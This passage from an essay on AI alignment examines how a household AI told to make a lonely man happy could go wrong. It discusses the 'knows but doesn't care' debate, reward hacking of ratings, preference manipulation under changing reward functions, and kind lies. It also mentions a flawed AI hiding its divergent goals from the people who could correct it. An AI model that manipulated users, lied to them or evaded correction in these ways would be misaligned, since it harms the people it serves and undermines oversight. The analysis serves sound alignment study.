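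Hibbard also wanted the machine to average happiness across people, so that it would gain nothing just by increasing their number. Averaging wouldn't stop the Golem Genie if its tiny minds counted as people. Adding 9,000 of them with a happiness of 10 to a town of 1,000 people with a happiness of 5 would raise the average to 9.5.

A strict hedonist would say that neither mistake has occurred, because the old man in bed is doing better than he ever has. Muehlhauser and Helm take people's dislike of such worlds as a sign that pleasure isn't the only thing they value. The hedonist can reply that people picture the silent room and the motionless body, when all that matters is how the man feels. People may also doubt that the device would keep working, although the example stipulates that it does. The hedonist can add that people value plenty of things that do them no good. These replies weaken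 the intuition, but some people would still refuse the implant for their fathers after setting aside the silent room and their doubts about the device.

Not all hedonists want the loop. The philosopher David Pearce, who hopes that biotechnology will abolish suffering, contrasts two futures in the title of his essay "On Utilitronium Shockwaves Versus Gradients of Bliss" (in Pearce 2017). Utilitronium is hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Gradients of bliss would keep the ups and downs of ordinary life but raise the whole range, so that even a bad day was pleasant. The second future still has room for friends and lunch clubs, but a maximizer of pleasure would reject it because every dip below the peak reduces the total pleasure.

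Someone who is sure the implant is good for the old man can still object to how he got it. Hedonism about welfare is a theory of what is good for him, and it doesn't imply that a machine may operate on him in his sleep.

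## Would a superintelligence know this is not what people meant?

Anyone who heard the daughter's instruction would know she did not mean a brain implant, and a machine clever enough to invent the implant should know it too. Hibbard raised one form of this objection, saying that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a person. Richard Loosemore, of Wells College, applied it to every scenario in which a kind goal leads to a horrible outcome, starting with Marcus's dopamine drip. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he concludes that the machines in these stories are too incoherent to be worth fearing.

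### Loosemore's argument

His reasoning goes roughly as follows.

1. The AI in these stories is so intelligent that nobody can stop it.
2. It concludes that kindness may require doing something to people violently against their will. If a person seriously proposed this, most of us would doubt his sanity.
3. An AI that intelligent knows that its own reasoning can go wrong. Its abstract concepts have blurry edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short, so its answer may depend on where it stopped.
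4. Its programmers tell it that they never intended the drip, and that the plan is a perfect example of such an error.
5. The story can continue only if the AI replies "I don't care". It must therefore treat its own conclusions as beyond question, which Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
6. Points 3 and 5 contradict each other, so no coherent superintelligence could behave this way.

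If someone did build such a machine, Loosemore expects it to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

He attributes the problem to one style of AI design, in which a system reasons with explicit statements and maximizes a number. He prefers what he calls swarm relaxation, in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can, much as neural networks do. The goals of such a system would be spread across all those elements, so one badly worded statement couldn't ruin everything. He points out that nobody had built a human-level AI of the logical kind, while about seven billion human minds of the other kind already existed.

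Loosemore says he asks only that the machine be logically consistent, though critics often accuse people who argue this way of expecting it to share human morals.

### Understanding and caring

Loosemore considers "I don't care" an absurd reply from a superintelligence, but his opponents think it is the likely one. Rob Bensinger, who later joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), summarized their answer in the title *The genie knows but doesn't care*.

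The daughter's AI understands her if it can predict what she would say about a plan. It cares if that prediction affects which plan it picks, whether or not it feels anything. Suppose it has worked out the following numbers.

| Plan | Her father's happiness (0–10) | Chance she would say "Yes, that's what I meant" |
|---|---|---|
| Leave him as he is | 3 | 2% |
| Arrange a daily call | 5 | 90% |
| Get him to the lunch club | 7 | 95% |
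| Put in an implant while he sleeps | 10 | 1% |

An AI that maximizes the middle column picks the implant. Even perfect forecasts in the last column wouldn't change its choice, because the choice doesn't depend on them. If engineers made the last column the score instead, the same AI with the same knowledge would choose the lunch club.

A commenter under Bensinger's essay gives a simpler case. A program calculates the path of a tennis ball so that it can hit the ball back with a racket, but a misplaced instruction makes the racket dodge every time. The programmer would call this a mistake, but the program's calculation is perfect and it has no false belief about the ball. Similarly, people may learn that evolution made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, and still use contraceptives.

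In *Ghosts in the Machine*, Yudkowsky attributes the confusion to a habit of imagining a ghost inside the computer that reads the instructions and decides how to follow them. There is only the program, so any good judgment about the instructions has to be part of it.

This weakens Loosemore's fifth step. An AI can admit that it makes errors and still choose the implant. If it gives the implant a 40 percent chance of failing and leaving the old man at 3, the expected result is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2, which is still higher than the lunch club's 7. The AI can learn from the daughter's protest that she dislikes the plan, but not that her father would be less happy.

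If the AI's goal were to do what she meant, it would treat her protest as evidence that it might have misunderstood her, and it would have good reason to stop. Loosemore's point about fallibility is a good one for such machines, if engineers can build them. Bensinger thinks building them is hard because programmers give a goal to an early version of the system, which doesn't yet understand much, and the later superintelligence inherits it. Telling the early version to become friendly once it is clever enough doesn't help much, because the programmers must still specify what counts as friendly.

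Loosemore's prediction that the AI would repair itself has the same weakness. A maximizer would judge the repair by its present goal. The repaired AI would choose the lunch club, leaving the old man at 7 instead of 10, so the repair would score badly. Understanding what people meant could even make things worse. Another comment under Bensinger's essay warns that a flawed AI, while people can still correct it, has an incentive to hide how far its goals have diverged from theirs. Predicting their objections more accurately would help it avoid provoking them.

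Loosemore's seven billion examples don't help him much on this point either. Human minds are flexible and sensitive to context, but some people are con men, who understand very well what their victims want and use that understanding to cheat them.

### Asking first

Loosemore also proposed that part of the AI's program, which he calls the checking code, compare its goals with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had already called a similar approach an extremely good idea in a 2011 paper. He then warned that an AI told to maximize the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring the programmers' brains.

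Loosemore finds this odd. If the AI has to check with the programmers before it acts, he asks, "why did it rewire their brains before asking them?" He suspects Yudkowsky assumes that efficiency exempts the AI from every other rule.

Yudkowsky and Loosemore are describing different machines. In Yudkowsky's version, the score is the programmers' satisfaction. Like the old man with his evening rating, they can be altered to raise the score. In Loosemore's version, the AI must ask the programmers before it carries out any plan, so they would hear about a plan to rewire them and refuse. His reply works against the rewiring scenario as long as this condition really does come before the score.

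The exact form of Loosemore's rule matters. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a fictional machine that rewinds time until it gets the outcome its user has defined. As a safeguard, it avoids any future in which the user presses a Regret Button. This still allows a future in which a burning beam kills the user before he can reach the button. Loosemore's rule is better because it requires the programmer's approval, which a dead programmer can't give, rather than just the absence of an objection.

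Asking for consent can still be a poor safeguard if the question is misleading. The daughter's AI might ask her, "May I adjust his evening medicine so that he sleeps better?" She agrees, but the new medicine also leaves him too contented to miss anyone. The AI has followed the rule by asking first. To prevent this, the rule would also have to cover what the AI tells her, and somebody would have to define what counts as a fair description.

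In later discussion, Loosemore suggested that the AI could sort its plans by whether they give people a choice or force something on them, and consult a sample of people about the forceful ones. He expected a swarm relaxation system to count psychological manipulation as force, because it would connect manipulation with deception and harm. That seems a reasonable guess about what such a system would understand. But the system might still not care enough to apply the concept strictly to a plan that scored well, and nobody had built one to test this.

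### What language models changed

Language models can now respond sensibly to vague requests in English, which computers could not do when Loosemore was writing. They are also large neural networks trained on examples, closer to the systems he favored than to the logical machines he criticized. Someone who asks a chatbot for ways to make a lonely father happy gets suggestions like the lunch club, not instructions for paralyzing his face into a grin.

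Matthew Barnett thought that MIRI's researchers should become more optimistic as a result. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, separates three achievements that are easy to run together:

- The AI understands what people value, somewhere inside it.
- People have a usable function, one they can ask how good an outcome is and get an answer about as sound as an ordinary person's.
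- The AI acts to bring about what that function rates highly.

Barnett accepts that MIRI never doubted the first and always thought the third was hard. He argues that its researchers also described the second as hard, and that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, had come close to achieving it. His evidence includes a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares of MIRI used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called the scene fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail that way. He says he is not claiming that GPT-4 cares about human values.

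Yudkowsky replied that at no time since 1996 had he thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He says the complexity of human wishes matters because engineers have to get all of it into the AI's preferences, which is harder than getting it into the AI's predictions.

Another critic in the thread questioned the value of a usable function, arguing that engineers could always have written a short program that calls a random phone number and asks whoever answers what is good, and nobody thought this solved any part of the problem. Defenders of Barnett's view answered that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes it. Stephen McAleese pointed out that developers already do something like this. They build the reward model for RLHF from a pretrained language model,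 so the reward model should start with everything the language model knows about what people want.

McAleese's point gives Barnett's argument some practical support, since an AI's understanding of what people mean can be used directly in the training signal. But strong optimization can still exploit a reward model's errors, as it did in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments. A function that matched an average person's judgment would be safe to consult about the lunch club but not safe for a maximizer to optimize.

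The thread also shows how hard it is to tell whether a present-day model cares. One commenter objected that critics declare such models to be merely predicting human preferences without saying what evidence would show otherwise. The objection is fair, since "it knows but doesn't care" explains nothing if no behavior could count against it. Vojta Kovarik, whose position was more testable, granted that current models do care about people's preferences, but said the worry had always been whether powerful ones would do so robustly. They would have to care about nothing that competes with those preferences, generalize correctly to new situations, and keep caring when they optimize much harder. He said he would become more hopeful if developers could make models that users cannot trick into breaking their rules, without relying on separate filters.

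Good behavior in ordinary conversation is some evidence about a model's goals, and better evidence than anyone had in 2014. But different goals can produce the same behavior until a model is able to do more. In the kitchen camera example, the two rules gave the same result for every plan until the AI could reach the lens.

### What the training rewards

Taking "happy" too literally and producing a frozen grin now looks like the least likely way for the daughter's AI to fail. If it runs on a language model, it probably understands her sentence as well as her neighbors would. Its behavior after a year in the flat depends more on what its training has rewarded than on how well it understands her. Africa and Ting's models, for example, had the same summarizing task whether they set the reward themselves or an outside measure did, so the inflated grades came from the reward and not from the wording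 of the instruction.

Suppose the company that makes the household AI keeps training it on the evening ratings from thousands of homes. In some homes, the AI urges a lonely man to try a lunch club. He is nervous among strangers and rates his days 2 for two weeks, then 7. In others, it tells a lonely man that his daughter worries about low scores, and he enters an 8 that evening. If training credits each conversation with that night's rating, the AI will learn to mention the daughter's worry more often and recommend the lunch club less often. Training on users' approval has taught chatbots to manipulate people in comparable ways.

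This can happen even if the AI isn't a maximizer and doesn't plan anything. It may just acquire a habit that led to high evening ratings. If the daughter asked it what she had meant by "happy", it could still give her a thoughtful answer about friendship and company, since the ratings would not have trained it out of giving that answer.

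## Changing what people want instead of giving it to them

Suppose the company that makes the household AI changes the AI's goal from making the old man happy to satisfying his desires. This looks like an improvement. He doesn't want an electrode in his head, so the AI loses points if it puts one there. It also has a reason to accept a refusal, which Powell found lacking in Hibbard's machine.

An AI scored on whether people's desires are met can talk a lonely man out of wanting company instead of finding him some. If it loses points for unmet desires, it could stop there. If it earns points for met ones, it would go further and give him a strong new desire that is very easy to meet, such as a desire to look at the wall.

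### Why new wants are cheaper

Muehlhauser and Helm argue that rewiring people to be content to lie on the ground would take fewer resources than building them a utopia. They assume that a desire is satisfied only if what the person wants really happens, so making people believe it has happened doesn't count. Rewiring still satisfies desires in this sense, because the rewired people want to lie on the ground and are really lying there.

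Besides using fewer resources, rewiring people gets around the fact that no utopia could satisfy all their current desires. Some of those desires contradict one another. Suppose a woman would rather spend her holiday by the sea than in the mountains, in the mountains than in a city, and in a city than by the sea. Wherever the AI sends her, she would rather be somewhere else. People also want things that only one of them can have. If two men want the same parking space, the AI can satisfy at most one of them unless it changes what the other wants.

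A friend might suggest the bicycle too, so changing what someone wants isn't sinister in itself. But a maximizer has no reason to limit this method to parking disputes. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Muehlhauser and Helm quote, warned in 2010 against an AI that fulfills people's values "by changing our values".

### Sour grapes

People do this to themselves. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the story, and he used the term "adaptive preferences" for desires that adjust to what is available without the person intending it.

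Two years after the last Thursday game, the old man might tell his daughter that cards always bored him. If he means it, an AI that considers only his present desires will conclude that he wants tea, television and quiet, which it can easily supply. The AI didn't cause this change, but it has a reason to preserve it, because one good afternoon at the lunch club could remind him of what he is missing and leave him with a desire that is hard to meet.

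Adaptation isn't always a loss, though. A violinist who injures her hand and comes to love teaching has also fitted her desires to what is available, and most people would say she has recovered. Reviving the old man's longing for his dead friends would not be kind. So his desires aren't necessarily a bad guide to how his life is going just because circumstances shaped them.

### The addictive drug

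Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes a case in which someone adds desires instead of removing them. A man offers to make your life go better by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. The man gives you ample supplies, so you always satisfy it in time. The injections cause no particular feeling, and you spend the rest of each day as you do now.

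Some versions of the desire-satisfaction theory are summative. They add points for each desire you fulfill and subtract points for each one you don't, with more points for stronger desires. Suppose that in Parfit's addiction example, the morning injection adds 9 points and your wish not to be an addict subtracts 3 a day. You gain 6 points a day, or 2,190 a year, from a habit you regret and don't enjoy. These figures are invented, but Parfit's argument only requires the cravings to be stronger than the regret. Strong cravings without pleasure are plausible, given the cocaine users who kept pressing a button they called worthless.

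Ignoring any desire that a person would rather not have doesn't solve this problem. Someone in great pain intensely wants the pain to stop, and would rather not have that desire. If the desire didn't count, his pain couldn't be bad for him.

Parfit favors counting only global preferences, which are about a whole life or a part of one considered as a whole. Before taking the drug, you would prefer not to become an addict, and once addicted, you would prefer to be cured, so both global preferences are against the drug.

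This answer works because the addict regrets his habit, but a capable AI would remove that regret. A better drug would leave him glad of the habit, so he would prefer whichever life he ended up with. Parfit has a rule for such cases, which he illustrates with a choice between going to a party and staying at home to read *King Lear*. If someone would be glad of either choice afterward, but only mildly glad of the party and very glad of the play, Parfit says the play gives him the better evening. The rule is sensible for comparing two evenings, but an AI that can set how glad a man will be could make either life come out better.

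### Criteria for a legitimate change

Ordinary help also changes desires, as when a neighbor coaxes the old man into gardening. An AI that never affected anyone's desires would therefore be a poor helper, if it were possible at all. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop abstract, says that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. To follow this rule, a designer needs a way to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

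On one approach, a change in what a person wants is legitimate if he reached it by thinking about accurate information, and illegitimate if something bypassed his judgment. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) uses a similar criterion for a narrower problem, in which people's moral judgments shift while an AI is learning from them. If they changed their minds because they thought more carefully, the AI should follow the later judgments. If the shifts are closer to random, the designers should use training methods that resist noise.

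An AI could pass this test and still talk the old man out of having friends. Suppose it tells him only true things and answers every question honestly. Over a few days it mentions that the lunch club's soup is thin, that one member interrupts people, and that the bus there often runs late, but never how much the members laugh. After a month he reasons soundly from what he has heard and decides to stay at home. The test is also too strict in other cases. An antidepressant that restored his interest in people would fail it, because the drug would work without any reasoning on his part.

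Prior endorsement allows a change only if the person would have approved of it beforehand. The old man would be appalled at the idea of coming to despise company, so the test rules that change out. But it can also rule out good changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and endorses the unhealthy patterns of thought that are making him ill. Good therapy would change those patterns, and he would object in advance. Prior endorsement can also allow too much. In another of the paper's examples, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. He would approve of an AI encouraging him, but if he becomes a poet, he will hate it.

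Under the later-endorsement test, changing what a person wants is acceptable if the person approves of the change afterward. Carroll and colleagues attribute a version of this test to the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who hold that a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects judge themselves better off. The test can fail, as in the case of Alice, who asks her AI to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. The AI's training rewards her future satisfaction, and it finds that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating fast food with a clear conscience and is fully satisfied with her assistant, though the Alice who made the original request would be horrified.

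The philosopher Richard Pettigrew saw that a manipulated person is a poor judge of the manipulation, and proposed that people should endorse a nudge both before and after it. This test excludes what happened to Alice and Derek, but also the therapy that Charlie would have been grateful for. Its result also depends on what counts as one change. Suppose the old man wants 20 hours of company a week and thinks an hour more or less makes no difference. He would approve of coming to want 19, and once he wanted 19 he would still approve. After twenty such changes he would want none, though each change passed the test. Only comparing what he wants at the end with what he wanted at the start would reveal the problem, so somebody would have to decide how far back to look.

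### Rewards that change

Carroll and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, describe this problem mathematically. They start from the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP specifies the possible states of the world, the agent's available actions, the probability that each action moves the world from one state to another, and the reward for each step. The agent tries to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the largest expected total reward over a number of steps called the horizon, *H*.

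The usual model has one reward function, which never changes. Their Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, lets it change with the person. It consists of:

- *S*, the possible states of the world;
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person, each written θ, where a cognitive state includes anything that affects how he evaluates things, such as his preferences, beliefs and moods;
- *A*, the actions the AI can take;
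- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), the chance that action *a* moves the world from *s* to *s*′ and the person from θ to θ′;
- *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the reward that a person in cognitive state θ would give to that step.

Someone in one cognitive state can evaluate steps that take place while he is in another. A sober man, for example, has views about what his friends should do when he is drunk. The total reward is therefore undefined until somebody decides which cognitive state θ should evaluate each step. If some policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach, the decision doesn't matter. If no policy is, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

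### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, the AI at each step either shows Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer at the next step, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural cognitive state.

| | AI does nothing | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's evaluation | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob's evaluation | −100 | +100 |

Natural Bob wants the AI never to show him such material, even when he has become a believer, while Influenced Bob wants the AI always to show it to him, so no policy is best for both.

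Now suppose Bob scores each step by the preferences he has at that step. He starts in his natural state, so he gives the first dose of conspiracy theories −100. By the second dose he is a believer, and he gives it and every later dose +100. Over *H* steps, constant influence earns 100*H* − 200, and doing nothing earns 10*H*.

| Steps | Total if AI does nothing | Total if AI always influences |
|---|---|---|
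| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From three steps onward, the best policy is to make Bob a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. Carroll and colleagues point out that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks work in roughly this way, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. The old man's evening rating works the same way, since he gives it as the person he has become by then.

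A general rule that looks only at the states and the numbers can't discount influenced Bob's opinion without also discounting influenced Diana's, because the two problems are mathematically identical. Diana is lying on the couch, tired, scrolling through bad news, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. She hates the nudge while she is tired, but once she is energized she is glad of it and wants more, even for the times when she will be tired again. Many people would side with the later Diana and the earlier Bob, but no such rule can side with both.

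An AI can also earn a higher total score by making a person more generous with his scores. Suppose that in one cognitive state, a person gives 5 when the AI does nothing and 0 when it influences him, while in another he gives 25 and 20. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50, but influencing him until the last step and then stopping earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The AI therefore pushes him into the state where he gives higher scores, even though he prefers it to do nothing in both states.

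### When influence pays

Carroll and colleagues prove that this pattern is general, at least in a simple class of problems. In a two-reward DR-MDP, the person starts in a natural state *N* and can move to an influenced state *I* only if the AI takes a particular action. The person can never return to *N*, and nothing happens by chance. The proof doesn't cover Bob, because he recovers whenever the AI does nothing.

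Write *r̄*(π, *s*, θ) for the average reward per step that policy π earns in the very long run, starting from world state *s* and cognitive state θ, when the person who is there at each step does the evaluating. Let *s*₀ be the starting state of the world and *s*′ its state just after the influence. The theorem says that if some policy π satisfies

*r̄*(π, *s*′, *I*) − max *r̄*(π′, *s*₀, *N*) > ε,

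where ε is a positive number and the maximum runs over every policy π′ that never influences the person, then for a long enough horizon every optimal policy influences him. In words, if the influenced person can be kept even slightly more satisfied, on average, than the uninfluenced one, a sufficiently patient AI will change him.

In the proof, the influencing policy reaches the influenced state in a limited number of steps, so it can fall behind its rivals by only a limited amount. After that it gains on them by more than ε per step on average, so over enough steps it more than makes up any such loss.

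Suppose the best honest plan keeps the old man at 7. The AI could instead spend 100 days persuading him that people are tiresome. He would be miserable during those days and give 4, but afterwards he would be content alone and give 10. Compared with the honest plan, persuasion loses 300 points and then gains 3 a day, so its total is higher if the horizon is longer than 200 days.

The theorem's inequality can also hold when the influence is good, as when a teacher bores a boy with scales for a year and leaves him with a lifelong love of music. The theorem also applies only to the best possible policy, which training may never find.

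Giving an AI a short planning horizon prevents some kinds of influence but favors others. An AI that looks only a week ahead has no use for a plan that takes 200 days to work. But clickbait wins a click now and loses the user's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further may not. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influence is worthwhile for the AI at horizons from 6 to 15 steps, but not at shorter or longer ones. A system that its designer thinks is short-sighted can also end up behaving like a long-range planner if it picks whatever it predicts will lead to the longest visit and its makers keep retraining it on the results.

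### Eight answers to whose evaluation counts

Carroll and colleagues then compare eight objectives that differ in which cognitive state they use for evaluation. The table gives the best policy for Bob under each objective for horizons of at least three steps, except for the myopic objective, which always uses a one-step horizon.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What the AI does with Bob | How it fails |
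|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step evaluates that step | Makes him a conspiracy theorist | Pays the AI to move him into a state that gives higher scores |
| Final | The person at the end evaluates every step | Makes him a conspiracy theorist | His earlier views count for nothing, so influence can pay even over a single step |
| Initial | The person at the start evaluates every step | Leaves him as it found him, believer or not | Locks in his starting views, and pushes Derek into poetry |
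| Natural shifts | The person he would have become if the AI had done nothing | Nothing | Gives up on improving his views beyond that, and still pushes Derek |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how his cognitive state would have developed | Nothing | Forbids good influence too, and often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The person now, and the AI looks one step ahead | Nothing if he isn't a believer, more conspiracy theories if he is | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
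| Privileged | One cognitive state that the designers choose | Whatever the chosen Bob wants | Somebody has to choose correctly, and it can still push Derek |
| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state he could reach must like the policy at least as well as inaction | Nothing | Often only inaction qualifies |

The final objective resembles RLHF, because raters usually judge a chatbot's answer after reading it, when it has already had its effect on them.

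Derek's case is a problem for several objectives that seem safe. The initial objective counts only the judgment of the ambitious young man, so the AI pushes him into the life of a poet and keeps him there, even though the poet scores every step −10. The AI changes his desires only as a side effect of giving him what he asked for. The natural-shifts objective gives the same result, because Derek would have stayed ambitious if the AI had left him alone.

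Objectives that defer to a person's natural development have another weakness, because people can naturally stop wanting what they can't have. Left alone, the old man might slowly lose interest in other people. Under natural shifts, the AI would judge the lunch club by the preferences he would have after becoming a recluse. Under the constrained objective, it couldn't take him there at all if the visits would keep him interested in other people.

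ParetoUD is the most careful of the eight. UD stands for "unambiguously desirable", meaning that no reachable version of the person would rather the AI had done nothing. Among the policies that meet this condition, the AI picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues describe ParetoUD as a generalization of Pettigrew's before-and-after condition. It works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The would-be cook and the would-be teacher disagree about which career is best, but they and the undecided Taylor all think staying stuck is worst. The AI may therefore encourage either career, though the rule doesn't determine which.

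This test works badly for the old man. The AI could talk him into becoming a recluse, so the recluse's opinion counts even if the AI never creates him. The recluse would rather have been left alone than taken to lunch, so the lunch club fails the test. A more persuasive AI could produce more versions of the old man, which makes it more likely that one of them objects to any given kindness.

### Objections to the numbers

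A defender of the real-time objective could object that if becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad, natural Bob should score it far below −100. Over ten steps, he would have to score the first dose below −800 to make inaction the better policy. But influenced Bob could respond by raising his own scores, and natural Bob would then have to go lower still. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and see no natural place for it to stop. Adding up the scores also assumes that 100 points from one Bob count the same as 100 from the other, which economists and philosophers dispute.

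They admit that their examples are tiny and that the ambiguity depends on the numbers they chose, though they think a person might plausibly give those numbers if asked. The examples prove only that each objective can fail, not how often real systems would. The model also assumes that the AI knows every cognitive state the person could reach and how he would get there, which somebody would in practice have to learn from data. That assumption strengthens the result in one respect, since it shows that a person's possible selves can disagree even when the AI has perfect information about them.

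Carroll and colleagues also prove that once a designer has chosen an objective, the problem can be rewritten as an ordinary MDP with a single fixed reward. A standard learning algorithm can then optimize that objective, but the designer still has to choose it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that, in alignment generally, people partly construct their preferences while interacting with a system. An AI judged only on whether it satisfies the preferences people express could therefore score equally well by respecting those preferences or by shaping them.

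Neither paper offers a formula that gets every case right. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. A good friend would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, and most of us could say roughly why. But the friend isn't searching through all the ways Diana could change to find the one that would make her give the highest ratings.

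Their model can't directly represent an objection to the change itself. The old man may have no strong view about any particular evening and still object to becoming someone who doesn't want friends. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions evaluate the move from one cognitive state to another, so that this objection could be scored. But the recluse he became would also have a view of the move, presumably a favorable one, and a designer would still have to decide which view to trust.

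## Deceiving people for the sake of their happiness

The household AI can also make the old man happier by changing his beliefs rather than his desires. He has a son who moved abroad after a quarrel and has not called for two years. Most evenings the old man hopes for a call. The AI could write to the son and try to persuade him to call, or it could falsely tell the old man that his son called while he was asleep.

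The lie will usually score higher than the letter. Suppose a real call would raise his evening rating from 3 to 8, and the letter has a 20 percent chance of producing one. The letter's expected rating is then 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4. An invented call raises his rating only to 7, because he missed the conversation, but he believes the lie 98 percent of the time. Even if his rating drops to 0 whenever he sees through it, the lie's expected rating is 0.98 × 7, or about 6.9. The lie also works the same evening, while the letter might take months.

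Muehlhauser and Helm count only desires that really come true. They call this objective desire satisfaction, a term they take from Vogelstein (2010). Subjective desire satisfaction requires only that the person believes his desire has come true. A designer can intend the objective kind and still end up with the subjective kind, because the old man rates his day according to what he believes about it. A score based on the telephone company's records would give no credit for the invented call. But those records wouldn't show whether a call was warm, and much of what he cares about leaves no record at all.

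### Asimov's liar

In Isaac Asimov's story "Liar!" (1941), a manufacturing fault gives a robot called Herbie the power to read minds. Herbie can see how much bad news would hurt people, and it counts hurt feelings among the injuries that Asimov's laws forbid, so it tells people what they hope to hear. It tells Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, that the colleague she secretly loves is in love with her. It tells an ambitious mathematician that the director has resigned and chosen him as successor. Calvin then learns that her colleague is about to marry someone else, and the mathematician defies the director, who has no intention of leaving. When Calvin confronts Herbie with the harm, it finds that any answer would hurt someone, and its mind breaks down.

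Herbie considers only the listener's first reaction, like a recommender that chooses clickbait. A machine that also considered later reactions would avoid that mistake, but not necessarily by telling the truth. It could invent a reason for the colleague's coldness and make sure that Calvin never heard about the wedding. If a kind lie is wrong only because finding out is painful, then a liar skillful enough never to be found out does nothing wrong.

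The deception in Asimov's "Satisfaction Guaranteed" (1951) is more successful. A household robot tries to raise the self-esteem of Claire Belmont, the woman it works for, by letting her neighbors see it kissing her and mistake it for her lover. Her self-esteem improves, but she falls in love with the robot.

### The case for kind lies

To a utilitarian, a lie that comforts one person and harms nobody looks permissible, perhaps even obligatory. The utilitarian John Stuart Mill thought lying did serious harm by weakening people's trust in one another's word, but he allowed an exception for keeping bad news from someone dangerously ill. Kant allowed no exceptions. *Does telling white lies signal pro-social preferences?* (2015) defines black lies as those that benefit the liar at another's expense and white lies as those that benefit someone else. It notes that a person who wants to do right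 by others can feel torn between providing that benefit and telling the truth.

Doctors used to act on Mill's exception routinely. In a 1961 survey of American doctors, about 90 percent preferred not to tell cancer patients their diagnosis. When researchers asked hospital doctors the same questions in the late 1970s, 97 percent preferred to tell patients. This was probably partly because treatments had improved, which gave patients more use for the truth.

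Placebos are a cleaner example because the false belief itself seems to help the patient. A doctor who presents a sugar pill as medicine may relieve real pain. But in a 2010 trial led by Ted Kaptchuk, patients with irritable bowel syndrome who knew they were taking placebos still reported more relief than patients who received no treatment. So for at least some complaints, a doctor may be able to provide much of the benefit without lying.

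Dementia is a hard case for a flat ban on deception. Suppose a woman asks every afternoon when her husband, who died ten years ago, will be home. If her carer tells her he is dead, she grieves as if for the first time, and by evening she has forgotten. Many carers say that he is still at work. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) discusses several such techniques and asks whether robots should use them to limit distress. The usual reasons for telling the truth are weak here because she can't remember it or act on it. Even so, a carer can often avoid both the lie and the bad news by asking her to talk about him.

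The old man has no dementia. He could act on the news that his son hasn't rung, for instance by picking up the telephone.

### The deceived businessman

The philosopher Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who dies content, believing that his family loved him, that his community respected him and that his business was sound. In fact his wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him because they wanted to borrow the car, the community flattered him to get his donations, and his partner was embezzling from the firm.

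Most people who hear the story think the businessman's life went worse than that of a man who believed the same things and was right. The two men felt the same, so a hedonist has to say their lives were equally good for them. On the objective version of the desire-satisfaction theory, the businessman did badly because he wanted his family to love him and they didn't. An objective-list theorist would say he lacked love and respect, whatever he believed.

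Hedonists can try to explain the reaction away by arguing that the wife and the partner behaved badly, and that readers may be confusing their anger at them with a judgment about his life. Readers also find it hard not to imagine the day he finds out. We can remove both distractions by supposing that an AI plays the family's parts over the telephone, purely for his benefit, and that he will never learn of it. Some readers will still pity him, but others may find that their pity went away with their anger. Robert Nozick's experience machine tests the same intuition on someone who knows about the illusion beforehand.

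Deception also affects what people do. Believing that his son has forgiven him, the old man stays in on lunch-club days in case his son rings again. He changes his will. He doesn't write the letter that might have ended the quarrel, because he thinks it is already over. Maurice Schweitzer, who studies deception at the Wharton School, gives a smaller example in an article by Advisory Board (2017). If he praises your bad presentation, you may volunteer to give it again and end up "much worse off". Philosophers usually discuss this in terms of autonomy, a person's ability to run his life by his own judgment. The old man still makes every decision himself, but the AI has chosen the information he bases them on.

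The AI lied to soften the son's absence, but the lie also gives it a reason to keep the son away. Once the old man thinks his son has called, he will want to call back, and the AI will have to say that the number has changed or imitate the son's voice. If the real son calls, he will mention that he never called before, and the rating will collapse.

### One liar in a million homes

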